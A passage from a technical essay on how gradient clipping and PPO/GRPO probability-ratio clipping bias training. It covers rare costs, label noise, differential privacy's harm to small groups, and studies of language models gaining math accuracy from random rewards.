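GRPO's division can make a rare disaster count no more than a mild penalty would. Gradient clipping can have a similar effect in ordinary training, because it limits how much an unusual example can change the model. Programmers use the term "gradient clipping" for three different operations.

- Error clipping limits the difference between a prediction and its target before the code computes a gradient. DQN, the agent with which DeepMind learned to play Atari video games, worked this way.
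- Per-example clipping computes a gradient for each training example and shortens any that exceeds a maximum length (its norm), then averages the results. Private training uses it.
- Batch clipping averages the examples' gradients first and shortens the average if it is too long. This is the usual version in language-model training.

In the earlier example of nine pushes of +1 and one of −20, clipping each push to a magnitude of 1 changes the average from −1.1 to +0.8, which reverses its direction. Clipping only the batch average to the same limit gives −1.0, which is slightly smaller but in the original direction.

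Error clipping with fixed targets is equivalent to training on a different loss, and so is per-example clipping in some simple models. Batch clipping has no equivalent loss in general, and any bias it causes comes from shortening some batches' gradients more than others.

### Clipping the error gives the Huber loss

Suppose a model predicts v for a quantity y and trains on half the squared error, ½(v − y)². The slope in v is v − y, the error itself. Error clipping holds this slope between −τ and τ, where τ is the limit. The loss with those slopes is

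½(v − y)² if |v − y| ≤ τ, and τ|v − y| − ½τ² otherwise.

This is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the gradient an outlier contributes with respect to the prediction has magnitude at most τ.

Now take an action that costs 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. Its average cost is 1, and that is what the squared error teaches the model to predict. If the code clips the error at 1, the costly cases pull the prediction up with a force of only 1, while the free cases pull it down with a force of v. The two balance when

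0.99 × v = 0.01 × 1,

so v is about 0.0101. The model understates the average cost by a factor of 99. It would learn the same value if the rare cost were a million.

For any other limit τ up to 99, the fitted value is τ/99, so a limit of 10 gives 0.10 and a limit of 50 gives 0.51. Only a limit of 99 or more gives the right answer, because the correct prediction has an error of 99 on the costly case.

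With a low limit, the fitted value depends mainly on whether the cost occurs more or less than half the time.

| Chance of a cost of 100 | True average | Fitted value, error clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 60 | 99.3 |

Clipping can bias predictions because the Huber loss with a low limit is close to the absolute loss, whose best prediction is the median. If outcomes are symmetric around their average, the median and the average are equal and clipping causes no bias. Rare disasters and rare windfalls make outcomes lopsided, so clipping pulls predictions away from the average.

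The bias can reverse a decision between this action and one that always carries a penalty of 0.5. A model with accurate estimates chooses the certain penalty, but a model trained with clipped errors chooses the risky action because it estimates that action's penalty at 0.01.

### Rare rewards in value learning

DQN learns by estimating the value of each action, meaning the total future reward it can expect. Its target for an estimate is the reward it just received plus a discounted estimate of the value of the next situation. If an action ends the game with a reward of 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, clipping the error at 1 again gives a value of about 0.01. The agent would then prefer a certain reward of 0.5. (DQN also clipped the rewards themselves, so this example applies to agents that clip only the error.)

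When a large reward arrives every time, however, clipping only slows learning. The errors all have the same sign, so the estimate rises in small steps until it reaches the correct value of 100.

Many programs describe this method as minimizing a Huber loss. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, point out that over a whole game it does not minimize any known loss. The target contains the agent's own estimates, which the update treats as fixed although they change. Where such updates settle is an open question. The calculation above is exact because the game ends after one action, so the target contains no estimate.

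They propose applying the Huber function to the average error in each situation, whereas DQN applies it to each error and then averages. In the example, the average error for an estimate of v is 1 − v, which is zero at the correct value of 1. So if every situation has its own estimate, their loss is minimized at the true expected return. Its solution differs from that of the squared error only when situations must share parameters and the model can't fit them all. The average error is hard to compute from one outcome at a time, so they introduce a second learned quantity to make the loss trainable.

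One of the paper's test problems closely resembles the example. The agent starts in a state with a 1% chance of ending the game at once with a reward of −1,000, and otherwise enters a random walk through 49 states. The paper compares the best solution under each loss with the true values. Here the Huber version did slightly better than the squared error. On another problem, in which two different states looked the same to the agent, the squared error's solution was about twenty times worse. On ordinary random walks, the squared error did slightly better. These comparisons support limiting the influence of a badly fitted state, but they don't measure how far DQN's own form of clipping undervalues a rare penalty.

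Patterson and colleagues also argue that an agent often doesn't need to know the exact size of a penalty. An agent walking along a cliff needs to know only that stepping off is worse than stepping forward. This holds when the fall is certain. But if a shortcut leads to a fall one time in a hundred, the agent has to weigh the time saved against the size of the penalty.

### Clipping each example's gradient

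A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, so the gradient for one example is its list of features multiplied by a single number, the slope of the loss. Clipping can only shrink that number. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) uses this to prove that, for convex losses in such models, per-example clipping is the same as training on another convex loss. This other loss is a straight line wherever the original is steep enough to be clipped.

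For regression with squared error, clipping each example's gradient again produces the Huber loss. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit on each example's error as the gradient limit divided by the norm of the example's feature vector. An example with features ten times as large has one-tenth the error limit, so a change of units can alter which examples lose influence.

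The same result shows what per-example clipping does to stated probabilities. Consider a yes/no classifier with a single adjustable logit. The gradient of the log loss is q − 1 when the event occurs and q when it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. For an event with a true probability p below one half, a limit c of at most 0.5 clips the occurrences but not the non-occurrences, and the two balance at

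q = c × p/(1 − p).

Likely events are the mirror image.

| True probability | Best report, limit 0.5 | Best report, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21% | 4% |
| 70% | 79% | 96% |
| 97% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Clipping makes this classifier's predictions too close to 0 or 1 because it shrinks the gradients from surprising outcomes, which would otherwise correct the overconfidence. If the limit is 1 or more, no gradient is clipped, and the classifier does best by predicting the true probability.

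Song and colleagues also constructed a problem in which no gradient is longer than 1, using logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes. With a clipping limit below 1/4, the trained model's loss stays a fixed amount above the best possible, no matter how much data it is trained on. Without clipping, the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

Song and colleagues proved that, for a classifier with three or more classes, the clipped gradients are not the slopes of any function. If they were slopes on a landscape, walking around a closed loop would always bring one back to the same height, but clipped gradients don't meet this condition. The result extends to common neural networks. In those models, per-example clipping has no effective objective, so one can study only where its updates lead. Song and colleagues note that such a model may still do well on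 the original loss in practice.

### Wrong labels

One argument for clipping is that a rare, large gradient may come from a mistake in the data. Suppose the action in the first example never costs anything, but a clerk mistyped 1% of the records as 100. The data are the same as in that example, but now the clipped estimate of 0.01 is nearly right and the unclipped estimate of 1 is wrong.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, tested the argument for classifiers and found that ordinary clipping gives no general protection against label noise. They analyzed a linear binary classifier trained on one example at a time, where clipping turns the log loss into a Huber-style loss. That loss still rises without limit as the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong. They proved that random label flips can make the linear classifier that minimizes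 this loss no better than guessing, even on data that a straight line could separate perfectly.

This may be because the log loss's gradient with respect to a logit has magnitude at most 1, so a limit of 0.5 cuts it by no more than half. A mislabeled example still has far more influence than a correct one that the model already fits well, because the correct one's gradient is near zero.

Their alternative clips the slope with respect to the probability q that the model gave to the recorded label. For the log loss that slope is −1/q, which has no limit. With a threshold of τ, the loss becomes

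−log q if q is above 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τq otherwise.

With τ = 10, the loss never exceeds 3.3, and the gradient on the logit shrinks toward zero as the label's probability q does, so training does little to fit labels with very low probability. At q = 1% the gradient's magnitude is 0.10, compared with 0.99 for the log loss, and at q = 0.1% it is 0.01.

They tested this on image classifiers, using batch clipping with a limit of 0.1, after replacing some training labels at random. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

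| Training method | CIFAR-10, 0% corrupted | 40% | 60% | CIFAR-100, 0% corrupted | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 92.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Log loss, clipped | 88.3 | 56.7 | 44.2 | 28.8 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Modified loss | 91.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 44.4 | 18.5 |

Clipping helped only on CIFAR-10 with the most corruption. On CIFAR-100 it cut accuracy by more than half even with clean labels, which suggests the limit was too low for that task. The modified loss did much better than either, although on CIFAR-100 generalized cross-entropy, an existing robust loss, reached 29.9% at the highest corruption.

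The modified loss can reward a classifier for giving rare events zero probability, which these accuracy figures don't measure. Menon and colleagues proved that the loss preserves the right yes/no decision, and they consider it suitable for estimating probabilities if τ is large enough. But for an event with true probability p, the expected loss near q = 0 has a slope of 1 − p − τp. This slope is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + τ), so the best report is zero. With τ = 10, the classifier scores best by reporting zero for any event with less than a 9% chance. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.165 for a report of zero and 0.189 for a report of 5%. A floor on the observed outcome's probability creates the same incentive, though a typical floor is much smaller.

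Later methods set the limit differently but have the same problem. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) scales down the logit vector when its norm is too large, which caps the loss. With half the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, this raised accuracy from 70.9% to 84.4%, compared with 74.1% for the loss of Menon and colleagues. Clipping the logits also limits the model's confidence. With ten classes and every logit held between −2 and 2, no class can receive a probability above 86%.

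*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the clipping threshold throughout training. At each step, the method fits two bell curves to the examples' losses, treats the examples in the higher-loss curve as mislabeled, and chooses a threshold that keeps their average gradient only slightly above that of the others. Across five kinds of label error on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 60.4% for a fixed threshold. The method assumes that correctly labeled examples have lower losses than mislabeled ones. But a correctly labeled rare example can also have a high loss, and the method would then limit its gradient as if it were mislabeled.

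### Private training and small groups

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of the possible trained models. The standard training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. The clipping limits how much any person can contribute, and the noise hides the contribution. A programmer can't remove the clipping without losing the guarantee.

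Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that the resulting loss of accuracy falls mostly on small groups. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify handwritten digits using only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, compared with 77% and 98% with private training.

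They also tested clipping and noise separately, and each gave 93% on the 8s. With only clipping, the gradients for the 8s started at a length of 116 and fell below 20 after 50 epochs (passes through the data), so the network still learned the 8s, though less well. With only noise, the gradients for the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise. With both, the clipped gradients were about the same size as the noise, and learning nearly stopped.

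Late in private training, gradient lengths averaged about 110 for the 8s and 11 for the well-represented digits. If every example's gradient had its class's average length, the lengths would add up to 55,000 for 500 examples of 8 and 66,000 for 6,000 examples of 2, so the 8s' larger gradients would nearly make up for their smaller number. Clipping each gradient to a length of 1 would reduce the totals to 500 and 6,000, and the 8s would lose most of their influence relative to the 2s.

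The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. It also reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. Group size was not the only factor. In a task with photographs of plants and animals, the private model classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare.

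Clipping shortens the average gradient of a batch and turns it toward the examples that were clipped least. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects by training digit classifiers without noise. One network was trained with steps that had the unclipped direction but the clipped length, and another with steps that had the clipped direction but the unclipped length. The change in direction caused most of the loss in accuracy. The first network classified 93.5% of the underrepresented 8s correctly, and the second classified 84.1%. On the 2s, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%.

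They argue that direction errors are also worse than noise over a long run, because they accumulate. A higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, but it can't correct their direction.

This suggests that shortening every gradient by the same factor would help. An existing method, DPSGD-Global, does this with a factor chosen to bring even long gradients within the limit, and discards any that are still too long. Since the discarded gradients often belong to small groups, Esipova and colleagues clipped them instead, and adjusted the factor during training using a noisy count of how many gradients exceeded the bound. They compared both versions with DPSGD-F, a method from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) that gives each group its own clipping limit. The table gives accuracy in percent on digits and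 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which people with eyeglasses are a minority.

| Training method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | No eyeglasses | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| DPSGD-F | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| DPSGD-Global | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Adaptive version | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

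The adaptive version recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that the 8s had lost to privacy, and unlike DPSGD-F, it doesn't require knowing which group each person belongs to. Shortening all the gradients uniformly makes them smaller relative to the noise, so the method reduces the unfairness but doesn't eliminate the accuracy loss from privacy.

DP-SGD classified only 26% of the 8s correctly in this experiment and 77% in the earlier one, though 8s made up about 1% of the data in both. The networks and settings differed, and settings may also explain part of the wider pattern. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports that de Oliveira and colleagues objected to earlier studies reusing settings chosen for ordinary training. When they tuned the settings for private training, that training did not necessarily harm some groups more than others.

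Brown and colleagues varied the clipping limit in private linear regression and found that error can be lowest with heavy clipping, because a lower limit needs less noise. A team that picks the limit by average error may therefore choose one that severely clips gradients from small groups.

Researchers still disagree about which groups are harmed and why. The theoretical analysis in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) names three sources of unequal harm: differences in feature strength, clipping, and unequal amounts of data. Recent fixes still work by adjusting the clipping. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cutoff with a smooth one, and *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) bounds adaptive clipping limits to help minorities and groups that a model easily confuses with others.

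### Clipping the whole batch

Batch clipping can bias training even though it never changes the direction of a single update. A batch that contains a rare, high-loss example tends to have a larger gradient, which clipping shrinks more. Menon and colleagues note that no simple change to the loss reproduces this effect, since the amount of clipping depends on which other examples are in the batch.

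The effect of clipping depends heavily on batch size. The table uses the earlier example of a cost of 100 that occurs in 1% of cases, with the average gradient of each batch clipped at 1.

| Examples per batch | Batches with no costly case | Value where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | almost none | 1.00 |

With one example per batch, batch clipping is the same as per-example clipping. With 1,000, nearly every batch contains about ten of the rare examples, so its average gradient is close to the true average and the limit hardly ever applies. A limit that shortened every batch's gradient by the same factor would also be harmless, since it would only lower the learning rate. The bias is worst when a few batches contain most of the important information and the limit shortens only their gradients.

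In a large model, clipping applies one limit to the gradient across all parameters. If a corrupted document produces a huge gradient, clipping protects the model from it but also reduces how much the model learns from every other document in the batch.

The argument for batch clipping is that it stabilizes training. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* proves that clipped training can converge arbitrarily faster than training with a fixed step size when the objective can curve more sharply where the gradient is larger. Researchers have found this pattern in neural networks.

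A second argument concerns heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme gradients are so common that their variance may be infinite and ordinary training can fail. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Weak-$L^{\alpha}$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* that clipped training still converges with high probability under such noise. They mention GPT-3 and LLaMA among the language models trained with clipping, but their proofs cover smooth convex objectives, which are much simpler than a language model's.

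The same work bounds both the bias that clipping introduces and the clipped gradient's average squared error. If the chance of noise larger than u falls in proportion to 1/u^1.5, quadrupling the clipping limit halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the squared error. With a fixed limit, some error remains however long training continues, and the work proves that no analysis can remove it. To make this remaining error vanish, a programmer has to raise the limit for longer training runs.

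These guarantees concern the average loss, to which rare tokens contribute little, so a language model could satisfy them and still learn rare words or facts badly. The closest evidence comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained next-word predictors on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with and without a privacy method. The private model reached about the same overall accuracy as the ordinary one, roughly 18%, but used a smaller vocabulary and favored very common words. It did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies and much better for those with tiny ones. Because the privacy method clipped each user's update separately and added noise, the result can't be carried over to the batch clipping used in ordinary pretraining. A direct test would train the same language model with several batch clipping limits and compare the losses on rare and common tokens separately.

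## Clipping probability ratios: rare tokens and the random-reward puzzle

Gradient clipping limits how far one update can move a model's parameters. PPO and GRPO also use a clip that applies to individual tokens. Once training has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, the clip stops that token from contributing to further updates in the same direction. Bereket and Leskovec found that this clip left a forecaster's calibration intact, but its effect on reasoning models is harder to determine. In 2025, researchers reported that some language models became much better at mathematics after training on random rewards, and suggested that the clip was responsible.

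### How the clip works

Generating responses is slow, so programs usually reuse each batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, the model no longer matches the version that wrote the responses. PPO therefore calculates a ratio for every token,

r = (probability now) / (probability when the model wrote the response),

and maximizes the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

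A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps r between two bounds. Here ε sets the width of the allowed range and is commonly 0.2, rather than being a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If the advantage is positive, the expression rises with r up to 1.2 and is flat beyond it, so the gradient becomes zero and the token is no longer pushed up. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once r falls below 0.8. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient in all other cases, so the clip never blocks a move back toward the old probability. For example, a token with r below 0.8 still gets its full upward push from a good response.

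| Old probability | Upward push stops at | Downward push stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 90% | never | 72% |

Clipping never removes the upward push on a token that starts above 83.3% (1 divided by 1.2), because the token's probability would first have to exceed 100%. A token at 90%, for example, would have to reach 108%.

The limits reset with each new batch of responses, so a rare token can keep rising, but slowly. If its probability grows by 20% per batch, a token needs 22 batches to go from 1% to more than 50%. A token can still exceed the limit within a batch, because the push disappears only after the token has crossed it. One large update, or updates to other tokens that share the same parameters, can carry it further.

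At the first update on each batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip does nothing. A program with the clip in its code never clips if it makes only one update per batch.

### Better mathematics from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter math model. They replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with several worse ones, including a coin flip unrelated to the response. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

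| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy after 300 steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, when each response had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a random reward instead of 50%. At 0.1%, only about one in 60 groups of 16 responses contains a reward, and the model learns nothing from the others. When no response could earn a reward, accuracy did not change.

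Unlike Qwen, Llama and OLMo models mostly changed little or got worse under random rewards, even where correct rewards helped them. The benefit for Qwen also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, the imperfect rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

### How clipping could give noise a direction

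With random rewards, a response's advantage is unrelated to its content and averages zero, so without a clip, the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel on average. Shao and colleagues showed that the clip disturbs this balance because it depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose each advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and measure each push relative to its unclipped size.

| Ratio r of the token | Push if the advantage is +1 | Push if it is −1 | Average push |
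|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Below 0.8 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

When random updates move a token's probability outside the allowed range, later updates on average push it back. For a token at 85%, the top of the range is 102%, which a probability can't reach, so this push sometimes raises the token's probability but never lowers it. A token at 2% is pushed down as soon as it passes 2.4%. Over many batches, random rises in likely tokens tend to last, while later updates partly reverse those in unlikely ones. The model therefore does more of what it already did. When rewards are random, every policy has the same expected reward, so clipping biases the updates without changing which behavior scores best.

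Oertell, Zhan and colleagues showed the bias without a language model, using an agent that chose between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward whichever option the agent was more likely to choose at the start, while plain REINFORCE, which has no clip, did not. The clip is a likelier source of the drift than GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, because that division leaves the average advantage at zero when rewards are random.

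Reinforcing a model's existing habits raises accuracy only if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right. Without code it got 28% right. Shao and colleagues also report this second figure as 29% and 35%, but 28% fits the model's overall accuracy. After training on random rewards, the model used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right less often with code (21%) than without (40%), so reinforcing this habit could not help.

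More frequent code use can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising code use from 65% to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points. Better evidence that code use affects accuracy comes from a test that involved no training. When the researchers forced every answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

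### Experiments without the clip

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by disabling the clip in three ways. They deleted it from the code, enlarged the batch used for each update, and reduced the number of responses generated at a time. The last two left one update per batch of responses, so every ratio was still 1 at the time of the update. With the clip, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and increased the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. Without it, that probability stayed roughly constant, and accuracy did not improve reliably in 650 steps.

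These comparisons have weaknesses. Changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which by itself would slow any change in the model. Deleting the clip kept the number of updates the same, but the results then varied enormously with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues therefore left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their work, in June 2025. In the revised version of February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation.

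Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. They copied the training settings but prompted the model to put its answer in a box. Accuracy often rose in their runs without the clip and could fall in runs with it. The clip acted on only about 0.1% of tokens on average, and never on more than 0.2%.

They calculated that the typical unclipped update was at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction to it, and concluded that the correction was too small to teach the model anything. But comparing absolute sizes ignores how the two add up over many updates. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise, which grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias grows in proportion to their number. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore overtake it after about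 300 updates, and 300 training steps of eight updates each contain 2,400. The true correction may be smaller than the bound allows, or less consistent, but its size alone does not rule out an effect. The unclipped runs that improved are much stronger evidence, since they show that a model can gain from random rewards without a clip.

Oertell and colleagues' results on language models fall between these two. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which do not clip, left accuracy flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, with GRPO raising it under one random seed and lowering it under another. Chen and colleagues point out that this experiment used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, so the results are not directly comparable. The lower learning rate might explain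 why accuracy stayed flat without clipping here but not in Chen and colleagues' runs, because smaller random updates move the model less far from its starting point.

### Strong models and random rewards

If clipping is not why some models gain from random rewards, the reason may be how often they are already right, as Chen and colleagues propose. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the rewards for those n responses would exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. Coin-flip rewards misdirect some of that credit, and the average loss is also n(G − n)/G. With 16 responses, the average loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less.

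The formula explains why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it rises. The average loss equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given, which leaves zero for every model, strong or weak. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with 2 right answers out of 16 loses the same 1.75 as a model with 14.

Their experiments do support a link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved with them, although ordinary Llama models do not. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when Chen and colleagues trained it on harder problems from past AIME competitions, but two stronger models improved when trained on them. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also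 gained little, though Shao and colleagues had found that it improved slowly.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the quality of its responses. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully chosen data had begun. They trained each checkpoint 16 times, giving both the same stored responses and the same random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

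| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more even from the earlier one's responses, so the number of right answers that happen to earn a reward can't be the full explanation. Mao and colleagues argue that random updates sometimes make a dormant ability easier to use. In a related test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed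 between 14.5% and 23%.

The best runs gain much more than the average. Undirected changes to a weak model should also produce some average gain, because a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. A positive average is therefore not evidence of a consistent push toward right answers, though the later checkpoint's 80% is still just as surprising.

### Memorized test questions

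The Qwen models may also have seen the test questions during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none of the questions this way.

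Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on random arithmetic expressions that a program had generated after the model's release. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. The rewards also differed in form, because the correct one gave partial credit for near misses, but the contrast with the MATH-500 results is still striking.

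They also found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when questions were in the official chat format, which the models had not learned in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the models had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the papers' reported scores with official or standardized ones. They argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

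Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves use clipping to explain why random rewards can strengthen a memorized answer. The tokens in such an answer have very high probabilities, so the upper limit never restrains them. In their arithmetic problems, by contrast, a typical token had a probability of about 50%, and random updates seldom moved it outside 40% to 60%, so the clip added no bias. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

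Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole cause, because the distilled Llama model improved too. But they say this model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, which weakens the argument. The gains Mao and colleagues found on newly generated problems are better evidence, because the models could not have memorized the answers. Those problems resemble a well-known set of school arithmetic questions, though, so familiarity with the style may still have helped.

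*Spurious Rewards* and the bandit experiment show that clipping can turn random rewards into a preference for likely behavior. Chen and colleagues show that improvement doesn't require clipping, and Wu and colleagues show that memorization inflates the best-known result. A model could improve through any of these mechanisms if it can already answer in a better way than its default, such as by writing code, following a format or recalling a solution. Nobody has yet compared the mechanisms in one experiment with the same prompt, models and clean test problems, so *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open. In the meantime, a random-reward run is a useful control, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends. If a model trained with a new reward does better than the untrained model but no better than one trained with random rewards, it may have learned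 nothing from the new reward itself.

### Clipping and the variety of outputs

Clipping changes how varied a model's outputs are, whatever its effect on accuracy. The usual measure of this variety is entropy, the average of −log π over the model's choices of next token, where π is the probability of each token. A model that chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% has an entropy of 0.36, compared with 1.10 if all three are equally likely. During reinforcement learning, entropy often falls until a model gives nearly the same response every time, which leaves few differences between responses for it to learn from.

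Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the two clipping limits have opposite effects under certain conditions. They used random rewards to isolate the clip, since the rewards then have no effect of their own on average. For a small update in one of the two idealized algorithms they studied, the change in entropy is proportional to

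p_low × (S_low − H) − p_high × (S_high − H).

H is the current entropy. The model currently gives a total probability of p_low to tokens whose ratios are below the lower limit and p_high to tokens whose ratios are above the upper limit. S_low and S_high are the average values of −log π for these two groups.

In the three-token example, the 1% token has a −log π of 4.6, far above the average of 0.36, which is the entropy. If the token has risen past the upper limit, the clip leaves only downward pushes, so the token becomes rarer and entropy falls. If it has fallen past the lower limit, the clip leaves only upward pushes, and entropy rises. The 90% token has a −log π of 0.11, below the average, so both effects would reverse, but this token can never reach the upper limit.

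The result therefore depends on the clipped tokens being rarer than average. Park and colleagues argue that this is typical of pretrained language models, which put most of their probability on a few tokens at each step, but they do not claim that it holds for every policy. The proof also assumes that each situation has its own parameters, whereas a real network shares parameters across situations.

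When the upper and lower limits are equally far from 1, the upper one seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and found that entropy fell steadily with the clip and rose without it. One reason may be that the upper limit is proportionally closer. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the logarithm of the ratio has to rise by 0.18 to reach the upper limit but fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one. Tokens whose probability has risen also carry more weight in the update, because the gradient is multiplied by the ratio.

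Park and colleagues then tested their account on mathematics problems with real rewards. They adjusted the two limits to control entropy and prevent its collapse. This also improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Researchers often use pass@k to measure how many different approaches a model can find.

The two groups disagree about how entropy affects accuracy. Park and colleagues describe falling entropy as the consistent driver of training on random rewards. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose, and on hard problems a model could become very confident in poor answers. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts that entropy can rise or fall without clipping. For a choice between two options, random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier option's probability is below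 about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher.

### Rare tokens in reasoning

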